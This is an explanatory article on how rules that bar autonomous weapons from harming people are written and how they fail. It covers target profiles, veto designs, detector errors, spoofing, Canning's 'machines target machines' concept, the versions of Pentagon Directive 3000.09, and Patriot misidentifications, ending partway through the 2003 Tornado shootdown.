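# Autonomous weapons forbidden from harming people: how the prohibitions are written and how they fail

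## What a rule against harming people has to specify

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any artificial intelligence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), includes landmines in this class, as well as rapid-fire guns that defend ships against missiles, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find a target to dive into. The people who use such a weapon know what kind of target it should hit, but not which one it will hit, or exactly where and when.

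Mines aside, armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against objects such as incoming missiles, military radars and warships. The ICRC and many governments want a law that lets these weapons attack machines but never people. No treaty yet sets this rule for autonomous weapons in general. In September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 states agreed on a text about them. In November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which the talks take place, gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument but, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), left its legal force undecided. The draft under discussion in August 2026 contained no ban on weapons that target people, and the ICRC objected to this omission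 in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

The proposed limit concerns people, but the weapon has only sensor readings to go by, such as heat, shape, weight, speed, a radar echo or a score from image-classification software. Most problems with such rules arise because these readings can't reliably establish whether something is a person.

### From sensor reading to shot

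*Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, contrasts autonomous weapons with gunnery. A gunner applies force to a place and a time, whereas an autonomous weapon hits whatever fits a description within the area and hours a commander has set. That description, called the target profile, is the set of sensor readings that makes the weapon treat something as a target.

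People decide what kind of target to attack and whether the law allows it. They describe that kind of target as a profile of sensor readings and set a confidence threshold, which is how closely new readings must match the profile. Then they activate the weapon. After that, the software compares readings from the sensor with the profile, and the weapon fires if the match meets the threshold and no other rule blocks the shot.

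Humans choose the type of target for the Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars, and the drone finds the individual radars. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes the process in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Humans concluded in advance that active enemy radars are lawful targets, compiled a library of their signals and set the threshold for a match. The drone then orbits, searches for emissions, compares them with the library and dives on a match, without anyone inspecting that particular radar first. It breaks off if the radar stops transmitting.

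A profile only approximates what its makers had in mind. Article 36 gives the example of a commander using a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines to attack armoured vehicles in an area where civilians also drive. The civilian vehicles fit the profile just as well. Sari similarly points out that lawyers can establish that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but this does not establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

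A weapon that attacks only objects still counts as autonomous. The US Department of Defense's definition, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2026), depends on what the human operator does, not on what the target is. The *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), also keeps in its definition systems that can be used merely to damage objects. In September 2026 the group's chair stated for the record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that the characterization depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. This matters for a rule against harming people because a weapon built to destroy trucks may be capable of selecting a person.

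### What the law of war already covers

The law of war allows lethal attacks on combatants, who are roughly the members of a warring party's armed forces. Everyone else is a civilian, and the law forbids directing attacks at civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also forbids attacking combatants who are hors de combat, which means out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture.

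An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank is a military objective by nature. A hotel becomes one by use while troops sleep there, and stops being one after they leave. All other objects are civilian.

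The law permits an attack on a military objective even if the attacker expects civilians nearby to die, unless the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. When the attack is permitted, the attacker must still take feasible precautions.

A rule that keeps autonomous weapons from attacking people would protect even able-bodied enemy soldiers from those weapons, though a rifleman may lawfully shoot them. The ICRC argues for such a rule largely because a person's status can change quickly and sensors register little of the change. A soldier laying down a weapon to surrender may produce much the same readings as one about to shoulder a weapon.

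### Three prohibitions that sound alike

Suppose an autonomous weapon circles above a road. Its target profile is the outline and engine heat of an army supply truck. A soldier drives up in a truck of that type while a farmer stands a few metres away at the roadside. The weapon strikes, killing both. Whether it broke a rule against harming people depends on which of three rules its owner had adopted.

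The weapon did not violate the rule *do not aim at people*. Moyes (2019), writing for Article 36, supports a ban on all systems that use sensors to identify people as targets, but this weapon's sensors identified a truck. The target profile would be the same even if the commander cared nothing for the truck and wanted to kill the driver. The ICRC's recommended ban covers how weapons are used as well as how they are designed, so it might still apply to the commander, but someone would have to prove the intention.

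*Do not let people trigger the weapon.* Whether the weapon kept this rule depends on what its designers counted as a match. If the truck's outline and engine heat were enough, it did. But suppose the designers also required a warm body in the cab, to avoid wasting munitions on abandoned trucks. The driver's presence would then complete the match, so a person would trigger the weapon even though it still aims at trucks. The farmer could also trigger it if he stood beside a cold truck and his body heat raised the reading over the threshold.

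The weapon broke the rule *do not harm people* twice, by harming the driver and the farmer. Taken strictly, the rule forbids attacks on nearly every crewed machine, including tanks and warships. It is also far stricter than the law of war, under which the driver is a lawful target and the farmer's death is a harm that the attacker must weigh.

People who write about these weapons do not always distinguish the three, though Article 36 expressly separates its case against profiling people as targets from a case against harm to people as an outcome. The ICRC's proposed treaty language covers weapons triggered by a person's presence and weapons whose target profile represents a person. It does not cover the driver or the farmer in the original example. The ICRC would protect people like the farmer by other means, such as limits on where and for how long the weapon operates. The driver's case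 is harder. Vincent Boulanin and colleagues, whom the ICRC (2021) quotes in a note, observed that the ethical worry about machines killing people could extend to "inhabited military targets", meaning military vehicles, aircraft and buildings with people in them. If the objection to autonomous weapons is that no one should die because of a sensor reading, it is not obvious why a person inside a vehicle should be an exception. In *Targeting people* (2019), Article 36 accepts that a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used to attack people directly, would leave many urgent concerns unaddressed.

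### Two ways to build the rule

An engineer can build one of these prohibitions into a weapon by listing either what the weapon may attack or what must stop it from attacking.

A machines-only rule lets the weapon fire only at listed kinds of object. People are not on the list, so the weapon has no instruction to attack them or to look for them. In the truck example, the weapon would fire whether or not the farmer was there.

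A veto rule stops the weapon from firing when it detects a person or a protected sign, such as a red cross on a vehicle. Article 36 gives the formula as "Target profile is x, unless the proximity of y or z". The weapon therefore also needs a person detector, which is software that marks people in camera, thermal, radar or laser data and gives each mark a confidence score. With a working detector, the weapon would register the farmer and hold its fire, but it might not register the driver behind the windscreen.

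The two rules have different effects when a sensor fails. If fog or damage blinds the sensor of a machines-only weapon, nothing matches the list and the weapon does not fire. If fog blinds the person detector of a veto weapon but the truck's engine is still detectable, the weapon fires. The dangerous error under a machines-only rule is a false match, where the software mistakes a bus or a tractor for a listed vehicle. A veto rule adds the danger that the software fails to detect a person. A designer can combine the two, so that the weapon fires only at listed machines and only when the detector finds nobody nearby. The combined weapon still does not fire when its main sensor fails, but it protects bystanders only as well as its person detector can find them.

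Article 36 is wary of vetoes, partly because the law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. In practice, a veto reverses this presumption. It protects only the people and things that the detector recognises, which leaves civilians with the burden of being recognisable. Article 36 accepts that some vetoes are manageable, such as one that stops a ship's missile defence from firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. In that case there are few kinds of protected object, and they look much alike on radar.

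Sari points to the military drawback of programming a weapon to stop whenever it would have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Current systems can't make that judgement, so the weapon would have to stop for civilian property as well as for people, which in a town would mean stopping most of the time.

The ICRC holds that commanders must satisfy themselves, when they activate an autonomous weapon, that every possible strike will be lawful. Sari replies that there is no particular target to check at that point, so part of the checking has to happen later, when only the machine is there to do it. This reply is hard to rebut for a rule about people, because a farmer may walk up to a truck after the weapon has been activated. Either someone makes sure beforehand that the area is free of people, by fencing it or choosing open sea, or a sensor has to detect them at the time of the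 strike. According to the ICRC, most present users do the former, operating their weapons where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out.

### Missed persons and false persons

A person detector can make two kinds of error. It can fail to report a person who is present (a missed person), or it can report an object, such as a warm post or a scarecrow, as a person (a false person).

In an invented example, a weapon with a veto rule meets 1,000 possible engagements. In 50 of them, one person is in the danger area, where the shot could injure someone. The detector finds 95% of these people and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other 950 engagements. Then conditions change, perhaps the weather or the clothes people wear, and the detector finds only 60% of people.

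| Outcome (invented figures, averages) | Detector finds 95% | Detector finds 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Person present, weapon holds fire | 47.5 | 30 |
| Person present, weapon fires (missed person) | 2.5 | 20 |
| Nobody present, weapon holds fire (false person) | 19 | 19 |
| Nobody present, weapon fires | 931 | 931 |

Without a veto, the weapon would fire in all 50 cases where a person is present. The good detector cuts this to 2.5 cases and the degraded one to 20, eight times as many.

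The crew would have trouble noticing the change. They can observe how often the weapon refuses to fire, which falls from 66.5 to 49, and if they judge the detector by its interruptions, they will conclude that it has improved. They are annoyed at once when the detector blocks a shot by reporting a person who isn't there, but they find out about a missed person only if somebody goes and looks at where the weapon struck.

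Operators can trade one error for the other by moving the confidence threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lower threshold raises detection to 99% and false alarms to 10%. The weapon would then fire with a person present 0.5 times and hold fire needlessly 95 times. Many people would accept that trade in peacetime, but a crew under attack might well not, and someone on their side controls the threshold.

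How often the weapon fires with a person present also depends on how often people are in the danger area. If the same weapon, with its 95% detector, is moved from open country to a town where 500 of the 1,000 cases have a person in the danger area, it fires with a person present 25 times instead of 2.5. Article 36 fears that a veto could encourage this by making attacks seem acceptable in places where nobody would have allowed them without it. It suggests that users should have a duty to make their legal judgements as if the weapon would *not* identify and avoid civilians. A veto could then save lives in an attack that was lawful anyway, but could never be the reason for launching one.

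### Who gains from which error

These figures treat errors as random, but in war some people will want errors to happen, and which errors they want will depend on their goal. The ICRC lists spoofing and other deception among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime, and it says a commander must understand how the weapon reacts to such deception.

Someone who wants to reach the weapon unseen, to disable or steal it, benefits if its person detector misses him. If the detector also alerts a guard or an operator, a miss lets him approach without raising an alarm. But a weapon that has failed to detect him may fire at a vehicle he is passing. If the weapon's only rule is to target machines, he doesn't need a detection error, because people are not on its target list.

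Someone can protect a truck from a veto weapon with a heated dummy or a printed pattern that the detector reports as a human figure, because the weapon will then hold its fire. Article 36 raises a similar concern about the red cross and red crescent, warning that the emblem's own status would be at risk if it became known that it stops certain weapons. Real people next to the truck would work as well as a dummy, without any error by the detector. Using people this way is the old practice of human shields. A related practice is perfidy, where a fighter kills, injures or captures an enemy by falsely inviting the belief that the law protects him.

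A hypothetical adversary might also want the weapon to kill people so that its owner takes the blame. An owner who has announced that a weapon cannot harm people has given enemies a motive to make it do so, and they could do it without the victims' knowledge. With a veto weapon, the adversary would need civilians whom the detector is likely to miss, for example because of poor light or unusual clothing, and would have to get them close to something on the target list. With a machines-only weapon, it would be enough to bring civilians near a listed machine or put them in a vehicle that fits the target profile.

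The saboteur and the provocateur thus want the same error for opposite reasons, and in the weapon's records both may look like an ordinary detector failure. The owner can exploit that resemblance too, since a commander who finds the veto a nuisance can raise the confidence threshold until the interruptions stop, then blame the sensor for whatever follows.

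## The American rule: machines may select machines, people select people

In a 2006 set of briefing slides, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, John Canning, chief engineer of a division at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, proposed a way to use large numbers of armed robots without an operator for each one. He complained that the armed forces, to avoid killing someone by accident, had effectively "welded" an operator to every armed unmanned system, which hurt performance and raised costs. He wanted to free the operator without letting software decide whom to kill. His solution was to let machines target other machines and "let men target men".

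US military lawyers review every weapon the armed forces acquire, partly to check whether its users can direct it at lawful targets. Canning thought this was the critical issue for autonomous weapons. Such a weapon might have to distinguish a cruise ship from a warship, or people who are merely angry from a determined enemy. Software has a reasonable chance of telling the ships apart because they differ in shape and in the radars they carry, but it has much less evidence for telling the people apart. Canning's plan in effect let the machine identify the ships and left judgments about people to human operators.

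### What the law permits and what Canning left to machines

Canning drew one table of what the law lets a force target and another of the smaller set he would allow an autonomous weapon. Put side by side, they look like this:

| At the scene | Lawful to target | Canning's limit for machines |
|---|---|---|
| People and things are both military objectives | Both | Things, but not people |
| Only the things are military objectives | Things | Things |
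| Only the people are military objectives | People | Nothing ("won't target") |
| Neither people nor things are | Nothing ("can't target") | Nothing ("can't target") |

The machine may target only the launcher when a soldier stands beside it, and it does not fire at a soldier standing alone in a field. Canning used "won't" for the lone soldier and "can't" for attacks the law forbids, so he knew he was ruling out some attacks that the law allowed.

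Canning made no change for cases where only the things are military objectives, which leaves a gap in his plan. Suppose the enemy parks a howitzer in a village street with villagers nearby. Canning's machine may target the howitzer, but nothing on his list of required technologies would weigh the harm to the villagers against the military advantage. Under his restriction the software doesn't have to identify fighters, but someone still has to decide how much harm to the villagers destroying the howitzer would justify. Because Canning has removed the operator, nobody will make that decision unless a commander does so before sending the machine out.

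He argued that the United States had used weapons of this kind for decades. His examples were the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles close to a ship, the Patriot missile system, and an automatic mode of the Navy's Aegis air defences. Others were an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, which searched for its target by radar, and the CAPTOR mine, which listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and launched a torpedo. He wrote that each of these targets "the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer". People might still die, but as a secondary consequence of an attack on the weapon.

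The archery image suits a missile in flight, which carries no people. It suits a submarine much less well, because the crew are inside the target and a torpedo that sinks it will probably kill them all. CAPTOR complied with a rule against aiming at people, but just one of its torpedoes could kill a hundred of them, which a rule against harming people would forbid.

Canning also pointed out that anti-tank mines provoke less debate than anti-personnel mines, and he took this as evidence that people object to weapons that target people. But he attributed the outcry over anti-personnel mines to their remaining lethal for decades, which anti-tank mines can also do.

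For cases where a force needs to attack people, perhaps to disable the enemy's command structure, Canning proposed a "Dial-a-Level" of autonomy. On the autonomous setting, the machine finds and attacks weapons by itself. On the remote-control setting, an operator looks through its sensors and may select a person. Having one machine that does both is convenient, but it means that every machine under the rule already has the sensors and guns it needs to kill people, and only its software and the position of a switch prevent it from doing so. The Center for Public Integrity made a similar observation about later US systems, whose designers kept a human approval step that minor modifications could remove.

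If jamming cuts the radio link, the crew can no longer control the machine remotely, and it can't fire at approaching infantry unless someone has given it permission beforehand. Canning asked for secure, encrypted communications, which would make losing the link less likely, but an enemy who knows the rule has a good reason to attack the link.

### A rifle in a soldier's hands

The weapons Canning cites as precedents all attack large pieces of equipment or missiles in flight. But he also wanted machines to disarm people, and a rifle is a much harder case because the person is holding it.

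Canning's slides describe most of the steps. The machine would look for weapons with several sensors, including imaging radar and infrared and low-light cameras, because Canning expected no single sensor to be good enough. Its software would combine the readings, identify the rifle as a weapon and share information about unfamiliar weapons with other machines. It would then warn the soldier that it was targeting his weapon, perhaps through a Long-Range Acoustic Device, a loudspeaker that carries speech over a distance. If he kept hold of the rifle, the machine could try to drive him away from it with a non-lethal weapon such as Active Denial, a beam that painfully heats the skin. Finally, a stabilised gun that shoots faster and more accurately than a person would destroy the rifle. Canning summarised the enemy's choice as abandoning his weapon and living, or continuing to use it and dying.

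So a soldier who doesn't let go of his rifle may well be killed, and Canning accepts this. The gun aims at the rifle, but a man firing a rifle has his cheek against it. His death can accurately be called secondary because the software lists the rifle as its target, but that term indicates almost nothing about how likely he is to survive.

Canning quotes Major R. Craig Burton, a US Air Force lawyer, who explains that in many situations a force could target the gunman, the gun or both, and "legally there's no difference". The remark supports Canning by confirming that guns are lawful targets, but it also suggests that aiming at the gun brings little legal advantage. If the soldier is a lawful target, the law never required the machine to spare him. If he isn't, because he is badly wounded or is holding the rifle over his head to surrender, it is hard to see how naming the rifle as the target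 excuses a shot that will almost certainly kill him.

Canning's distinction between people and things works best for things that only armies own. A tank is a military objective by nature, but the same model of rifle may belong to a soldier or to a farmer guarding his goats. To tell whether the rifle is a lawful target, the machine has to determine who is holding it and why, which is the judgement Canning was trying to avoid.

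The rule has one advantage when a soldier wants to surrender. Sensors can't detect his decision, but they can measure the distance between him and his rifle. If he puts the weapon down and walks away, he gives the machine a fairly clear signal, and he might be safer facing it than facing a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier. But he has to hear the warning, understand it and have time to act on it.

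Two details of the plan don't fit its slogan. The machine would aim the heat beam at the soldier, so it would select a person as a target, though for nonlethal force. Canning also expected the machines to draw fire and proposed that they "kill the source", since the enemy would by then have shown hostile intent. If the source were a rifle, the machine would be firing at the rifleman's position.

The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* (2007) compared the proposal with Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which it called too restrictive for war robots. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, whereas Canning's rule restricts only what the robot aims at. The article's subheading reads "Droid-on-droid mayhem OK'd; machines to ask before snuffing humans", but a machine on Canning's autonomous setting would warn the rifleman without asking an operator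 before firing at the rifle.

### Recording the trick

Canning worried that an enemy might spoof the machines, feeding them false signals that caused them "to kill when they shouldn't", and that political support for the machines could then vanish almost at once. Such an enemy would be the provocateur described in the previous section.

As a remedy, Canning proposed recording the machine's sensor data before and during every engagement and downloading it afterwards. He compared this to the cameras in police cars, which provide evidence of what happened at a traffic stop. If the enemy had tricked the machine, the recording would supply "direct evidence of enemy guilt".

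A recording would be better than nothing, but a good trick changes what the sensors register, so the recording contains the same false picture. If someone fixes a dummy gun barrel to a bus, the data will show a bus with a gun barrel. This may help the owner explain why the machine fired, but it won't show who attached the barrel or whether the passengers knew about it. Investigators would need the wreck, witnesses or footage from another camera, which may be on ground the enemy controls.

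The owner also holds the recording, and people who already blame the owner have little reason to trust it. Canning mentions that the data could show the enemy's guilt, but not that it could show a badly written target list or a careless setting, which may be the best reason to keep it. The evidence also comes after the deaths, so an enemy who wants a week of damaging headlines can get them before anyone has finished analysing the data.

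### A directive that sounds like a ban

In November 2012, the Pentagon adopted a policy with a similar division between people and things. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), Directive 3000.09, let certain autonomous weapons select and engage targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". It stayed in force, with administrative changes in 2017, until the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it in January 2023. The corresponding phrase in the new version is "materiel targets", meaning military equipment.

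Neither phrase bans autonomous weapons that attack people, though each looks like a ban when read on its own. A hypothetical gun on the wall of a military base shows why. Its software picks out people walking towards the fence and shoots them, while an operator watches a screen and can stop it.

The Department of Defense's 2012 text lists the kinds of weapon that need only the ordinary approval for military purchases. The gun fails to qualify under each heading:

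- Semi-autonomous weapons are on the list. These engage only targets that an operator has selected, whereas the gun selects its own.
- Autonomous weapons are on the list if a human supervises them and they defend crewed bases or vehicles against attacks that are very fast or very numerous. The gun is supervised and defends a base, but it selects humans, and the exception removes it.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are on the list, for example some electronic jammers. The gun fires bullets at people.

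The next paragraph of the directive covered every weapon not on the list. These weapons needed approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and technology, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding. If all three approved a weapon both times, the Pentagon could build and use it. The wording about humans determined only whether a weapon needed their approval.

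The 2023 version reaches the same result more openly. It first requires senior review of autonomous weapons, then lists exemptions, which cover only weapons that engage "materiel targets". People are not materiel, so senior officials must review the gun. According to a flow chart in the directive, the developers proceed if the officials approve and stop if they don't.

The approval criteria also don't exclude the gun for shooting people. Before development, the officials must verify that the design allows commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, limits engagements to the time and area they intend, and accounts for risks to non-targets. They also check the plans for testing, the safeguards against failure and tampering, and a preliminary legal review. A gun that shoots attacking soldiers could in principle meet all these criteria. Officials might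 reject it because it might shoot a child who had lost a football, but that would be their judgement about this gun rather than a rule in the criteria.

Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, confirmed this reading at a briefing in January 2023, telling reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The Center for Public Integrity had also read the 2012 rules as requiring closer review by senior officials but prohibiting nothing.

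Horowitz also said that the directive doesn't cover science and technology work, so a laboratory can do early research on a gun that selects human targets without review by the three officials. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. The 2012 waiver clause did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 clause drops that exception, though a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to have lawyers review their autonomous weapons.

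A ban would be simpler to explain to the public. Defenders of the Pentagon's arrangement argue that it lets senior officials consider a particular weapon in a particular place, and that requiring their signatures discourages frivolous proposals. These arguments are reasonable, but the arrangement protects people only as well as the officials choose to, and neither enemies nor allies can rely on it.

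### What escapes review

Neither version depends on whether anyone is inside the target. An autonomous gun that defends a ship against aircraft can be exempt from senior review even when the aircraft have pilots. Under the directive, a weapon could therefore cause Canning's secondary deaths without any of the three officials having reviewed it.

The 2023 version widened the exemptions. The earlier version covered weapons defending crewed bases and weapons on board crewed platforms, such as ships, defending those platforms. The 2023 version adds networked defence, in which the weapon may be away from the place it protects, and the defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. So a robot boat could have a supervised autonomous gun that selects approaching speedboats, and the gun would need no senior review even if every speedboat had a crew. One can argue that an autonomous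 weapon protecting a crewed ship risks some lives to save others, but the robot boat has nobody on board. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles also doesn't require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack, as the other defensive exemption does.

Canning's rifle is a hard case for the 2023 text because a rifle is equipment. Suppose a supervised gun defends a base against a mass assault by shooting at the attackers' rifles. Under a literal reading, the gun needs no senior review because its targets are materiel, although it would kill nearly as many people as a gun aimed at their chests. Pentagon lawyers might well reject this reading, and they should, but they would have to argue from the rule's purpose because the wording doesn't settle the question. Yet the non-lethal part of Canning's plan clearly does need review. The text exempts non-lethal force only when it is used against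 equipment, so an autonomous heat beam aimed at people isn't exempt.

The exemptions apply to weapons "intended to be used" in the listed ways, and Pentagon officials must document this intention before development and before fielding. Commanders need approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in any other way. If commanders obey, a missile-defence gun won't become an anti-personnel gun on a field decision alone. But these rules govern intended use, so they can't prevent the gun from mistaking a person for an approved target.

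Both versions of the directive exclude all mines, including anti-personnel mines. A person can set off one of these by stepping on it, without any operator having selected that person. The exclusion also covers the CAPTOR mine, one of Canning's own precedents.

### Tricks as a design requirement

Canning wanted evidence of spoofing after the event, whereas Directive 3000.09 requires developers to prepare for it beforehand. Under the 2012 version, testing had to ensure that autonomous weapons function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries". The 2023 version adds that these adversaries will be taking "realistic and practicable countermeasures", and requires the armed services to make AI in weapons resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing. It also lowers the standard of proof a little, from measures that "ensure" the result to measures that provide "sufficient confidence" in it.

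The definitions fit Canning's scenario closely. If an enemy tricks a weapon into shooting civilians, the trick is a cause of "failure", a term that covers spoofing and decoys as well as broken parts. The shooting is an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. Developers must reduce the probability of such failures, but a weapon could achieve the lowest possible risk only by never firing, so the 2023 text requires "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" instead.

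This requirement applies to exempt weapons too, but with less supervision. A weapon that senior officials have approved needs a new senior review if the countermeasures the Pentagon expects against it change substantially. Exempt weapons never had a senior review. The services must still monitor them and retest them when conditions change, so someone should notice a new decoy, but that person works at a lower level and may belong to the service that bought the weapon.

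### The rewrite ordered in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedure by which US forces decide what to fire at. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV carried the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns that the speed of war may force the United States to adopt completely autonomous systems. Neither passage distinguishes weapons that attack people from weapons that attack equipment. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and says that unambiguous ethical guidelines are needed, but it doesn't supply any. The chapter describes a possible future, so it doesn't by itself exempt any weapon from Directive 3000.09.

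President Trump then ordered a rewrite of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and requires a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for reliable and controllable systems, rigorous testing and respect for the chain of command, as well as faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It contains no instruction about weapons that select people.

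This silence leaves the drafters a lot of freedom. The phrase "materiel targets" matters only as an exemption from senior review, so they could keep it and still weaken the rule, for example by letting a lower official approve weapons that attack people. They could also strengthen the rule by dropping the phrase and sending every autonomous weapon to review. Readers of the new directive will need to check who must approve each kind of weapon, as well as whether the phrase is still there.

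Several outsiders focused on the definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that they needed only an update. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed that the Pentagon treat the software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system itself. For the rule about people, this could matter more than any change to the word "materiel". A program that picks people out of surveillance data and sends them as targets to separate missiles would then count as a weapon system, a term readers now tend to associate with drones and guns.

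Some members of Congress worried that the update would reduce human control. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking what considerations were going into it. A Pentagon official told the outlet that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text does not support this, because it covers weapons that need no operator once activated and exempts some of them from senior review. A commander's decision about when and where to switch the weapon on may satisfy its requirement of appropriate human judgement.

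The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgement. It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require reports to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. NOTUS noted that the bill doesn't specify what that human judgement would involve. Horowitz, who had left government, was less concerned about the update because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he favoured a law that makes humans central to decisions about force. Reliability doesn't address the concern behind a rule that autonomous weapons may target only machines, because a reliable weapon can still be used against people.

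The Pentagon had already resisted outside restrictions. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes coercive measures the Pentagon took against the AI company Anthropic in February and March, after Anthropic refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

A search of news and official pages up to 2 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no updated directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new text without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 text is the latest public version found, and it is unknown whether a newer one exists and, if so, whether it keeps the materiel wording.

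In the meantime, on 28 September, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons, which mostly attack what the directive calls materiel. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish their reviews of these weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves time when nothing has changed, but if an enemy finds a new trick, someone has to recognise it as a material change before a new review can start.

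Two days later Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command's planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and to build unmanned systems quickly, cheaply and in large numbers. Building so many would bring back the problem Canning started from, because the command will have to find an operator for every armed machine or decide what the machines may attack without one.

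## Air defence that fires only at missiles and aircraft

Air defence crews have long had to decide in advance what a machine may attack, because an incoming missile can leave them too little time to decide during the attack. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the US AI policy advocacy group ARI, lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the systems that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. All three target only machines, specifically missiles and aircraft.

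Patriot, the US Army's truck-mounted missile system, has the best documented failures. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its missiles killed three allied airmen in eleven days, and several official bodies investigated.

### How a radar track becomes a target

A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. One echo gives the position of an object, and a series of echoes gives a track, from which a computer can work out speed, altitude, heading and rate of descent. The strength of the echo gives a rough idea of size. If the object is falling, the computer can also estimate where it will land.

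Patriot's software compares the track with descriptions of different threats. A ballistic missile, for instance, coasts along a steep arc after its motor burns out. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's own signals, so the crew sees it flying straight at them.

The other main piece of evidence comes from Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system in which the battery sends a coded radio query and the aircraft's transponder answers. IFF has five modes, which can be used alone or together. During the invasion all coalition aircraft used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, and there was also an encrypted Mode 4. A correct reply identifies the aircraft as a friend. No reply could mean an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder, but Patriot's software counted it as one of the signs of a hostile missile.

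Identification friend or foe (IFF) works as a veto: the battery fires at anything that flies like a missile unless it sends back a valid IFF reply. Article 36's objection to vetoes applies here too, because the people in the aircraft have to make themselves recognisable. They need a working transponder and the right codes, and the battery needs matching codes.

None of these readings shows whether a person is aboard. A pilot doesn't change a fighter jet's radar echo enough to be useful, and the transponder replies whether or not anyone is in the cockpit. The software can infer that people are aboard only from the type of aircraft, so a rule to fire only at missiles does not protect pilots if the software cannot tell their aircraft from a missile.

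After a match, Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). An engineer told Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, that its makers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. At that height, almost anything on the radar during a war would have been a warhead, and a few mistakes would hardly have mattered. Patriot works lower down, in air it may share with hundreds of friendly aircraft.

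The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. But after it upgraded the system to shoot at ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step, crews used the mode in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. His 1992 paper warning about this had no effect.

### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, Greenwich time, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it. The missile instantly killed the pilot and navigator, who had not tried to eject.

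The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

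The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because the programmers had based it on the many models available worldwide. A descending Tornado fitted it. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to identify false alarms.

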